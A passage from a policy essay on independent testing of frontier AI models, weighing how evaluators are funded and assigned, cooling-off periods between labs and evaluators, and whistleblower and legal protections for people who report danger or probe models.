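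A levy of 0.1% of revenue would cost the labs little. A lab just above California's revenue threshold would pay $500,000 a year, and one with revenue of $50 billion would pay $50 million, which is five times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. But a percentage levy would make the evaluators' budget grow with AI sales, so a fixed charge for each lab would be better. The trustees would also need protection from the labs, which would have a strong interest in who was appointed.

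Taxpayers could fund the testing instead, which would remove the labs' influence but increase the government's. The US testing centre stopped publishing reports on leading models after the administration told it to. A government would find it harder to block reports from a public fund with its own trustees, a budget fixed for several years and a duty to publish, though a legislature could still cut its funding.

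### Letting someone else choose

Paying evaluators from a pooled fund does little to reduce favouritism if labs still pick them. In the earlier hypothetical example, a lab that chose the lowest of three honest estimates reduced the apparent chance of harm from 10% to about 6.6%. If a third party picked one of the three at random and published the result, the average would return to 10%, though any single estimate could still be several points too high or too low.

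AI has too few qualified evaluators to assign them by lottery, as in Gujarat, and some have ties to a rival lab. A public body could instead keep a list of approved evaluators and assign one based on skill and conflicts of interest. The lab could object for a stated reason, such as poor security. But the evaluator might need weeks to learn an unfamiliar company's systems, and the lab would have to trust its most valuable secrets to people it hadn't chosen.

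Assignment could also go badly if the list of approved evaluators is poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a lab tested by an approved but incompetent evaluator could cite the approval after something went wrong. A more basic difficulty, according to the Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), is that people still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. An accrediting body can already check an evaluator's finances and security, but it can't certify testing methods until they work.

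### Waiting periods

A cooling-off rule would make people wait before moving between a lab and a team that evaluates it. American accounting law already has a one-year version for some audit staff. For AI, the rule should probably be stricter for people moving from an evaluator to a lab than for people moving the other way, because those who have left the lab no longer need a job from it.

A four-year ban on evaluating a former employer would temporarily deprive evaluators of some of their most useful people. A former lab engineer knows where the logs are and which dashboards nobody checks, but much of that knowledge would be out of date by the time the ban ended. Four years of disclosure, as *PNAS* requires, would have almost no downside. A one-year ban on joining a lab that one has just evaluated seems worthwhile, but evaluators would have to pay more to recruit people who accepted it.

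### Protection for evaluators who report danger

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only lab employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing serious risks. A METR researcher working at Anthropic's offices is METR's employee, so the person best placed to notice a danger may lack the protection that an Anthropic employee doing similar work has. Europe's whistleblower rules are broader. They can cover contractors and their staff, and since August 2026 they have applied to breaches of the AI Act. They don't cover every danger, because a model can be dangerous even when its developer has broken no law.

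Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a three-university workshop called for legal protection for outside evaluators. A researcher who tries to make a public model misbehave may be breaking the company's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. Many software companies promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. A law could require AI companies to make the same promise to people who test their models.

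The main drawback of whistleblower protection is that someone could leak trade secrets or dangerous information and call it whistleblowing. Legislators could reduce this risk by always protecting reports to a regulator, but protecting public disclosure only if the regulator fails to respond or the danger is immediate. The regulator would need staff who could tell a real warning from a mistaken one, which takes much the same expertise as testing models. Even a good law would mainly protect evaluators from lawsuits and dismissal. A lab could still decline to invite them back, and they would struggle to prove why.
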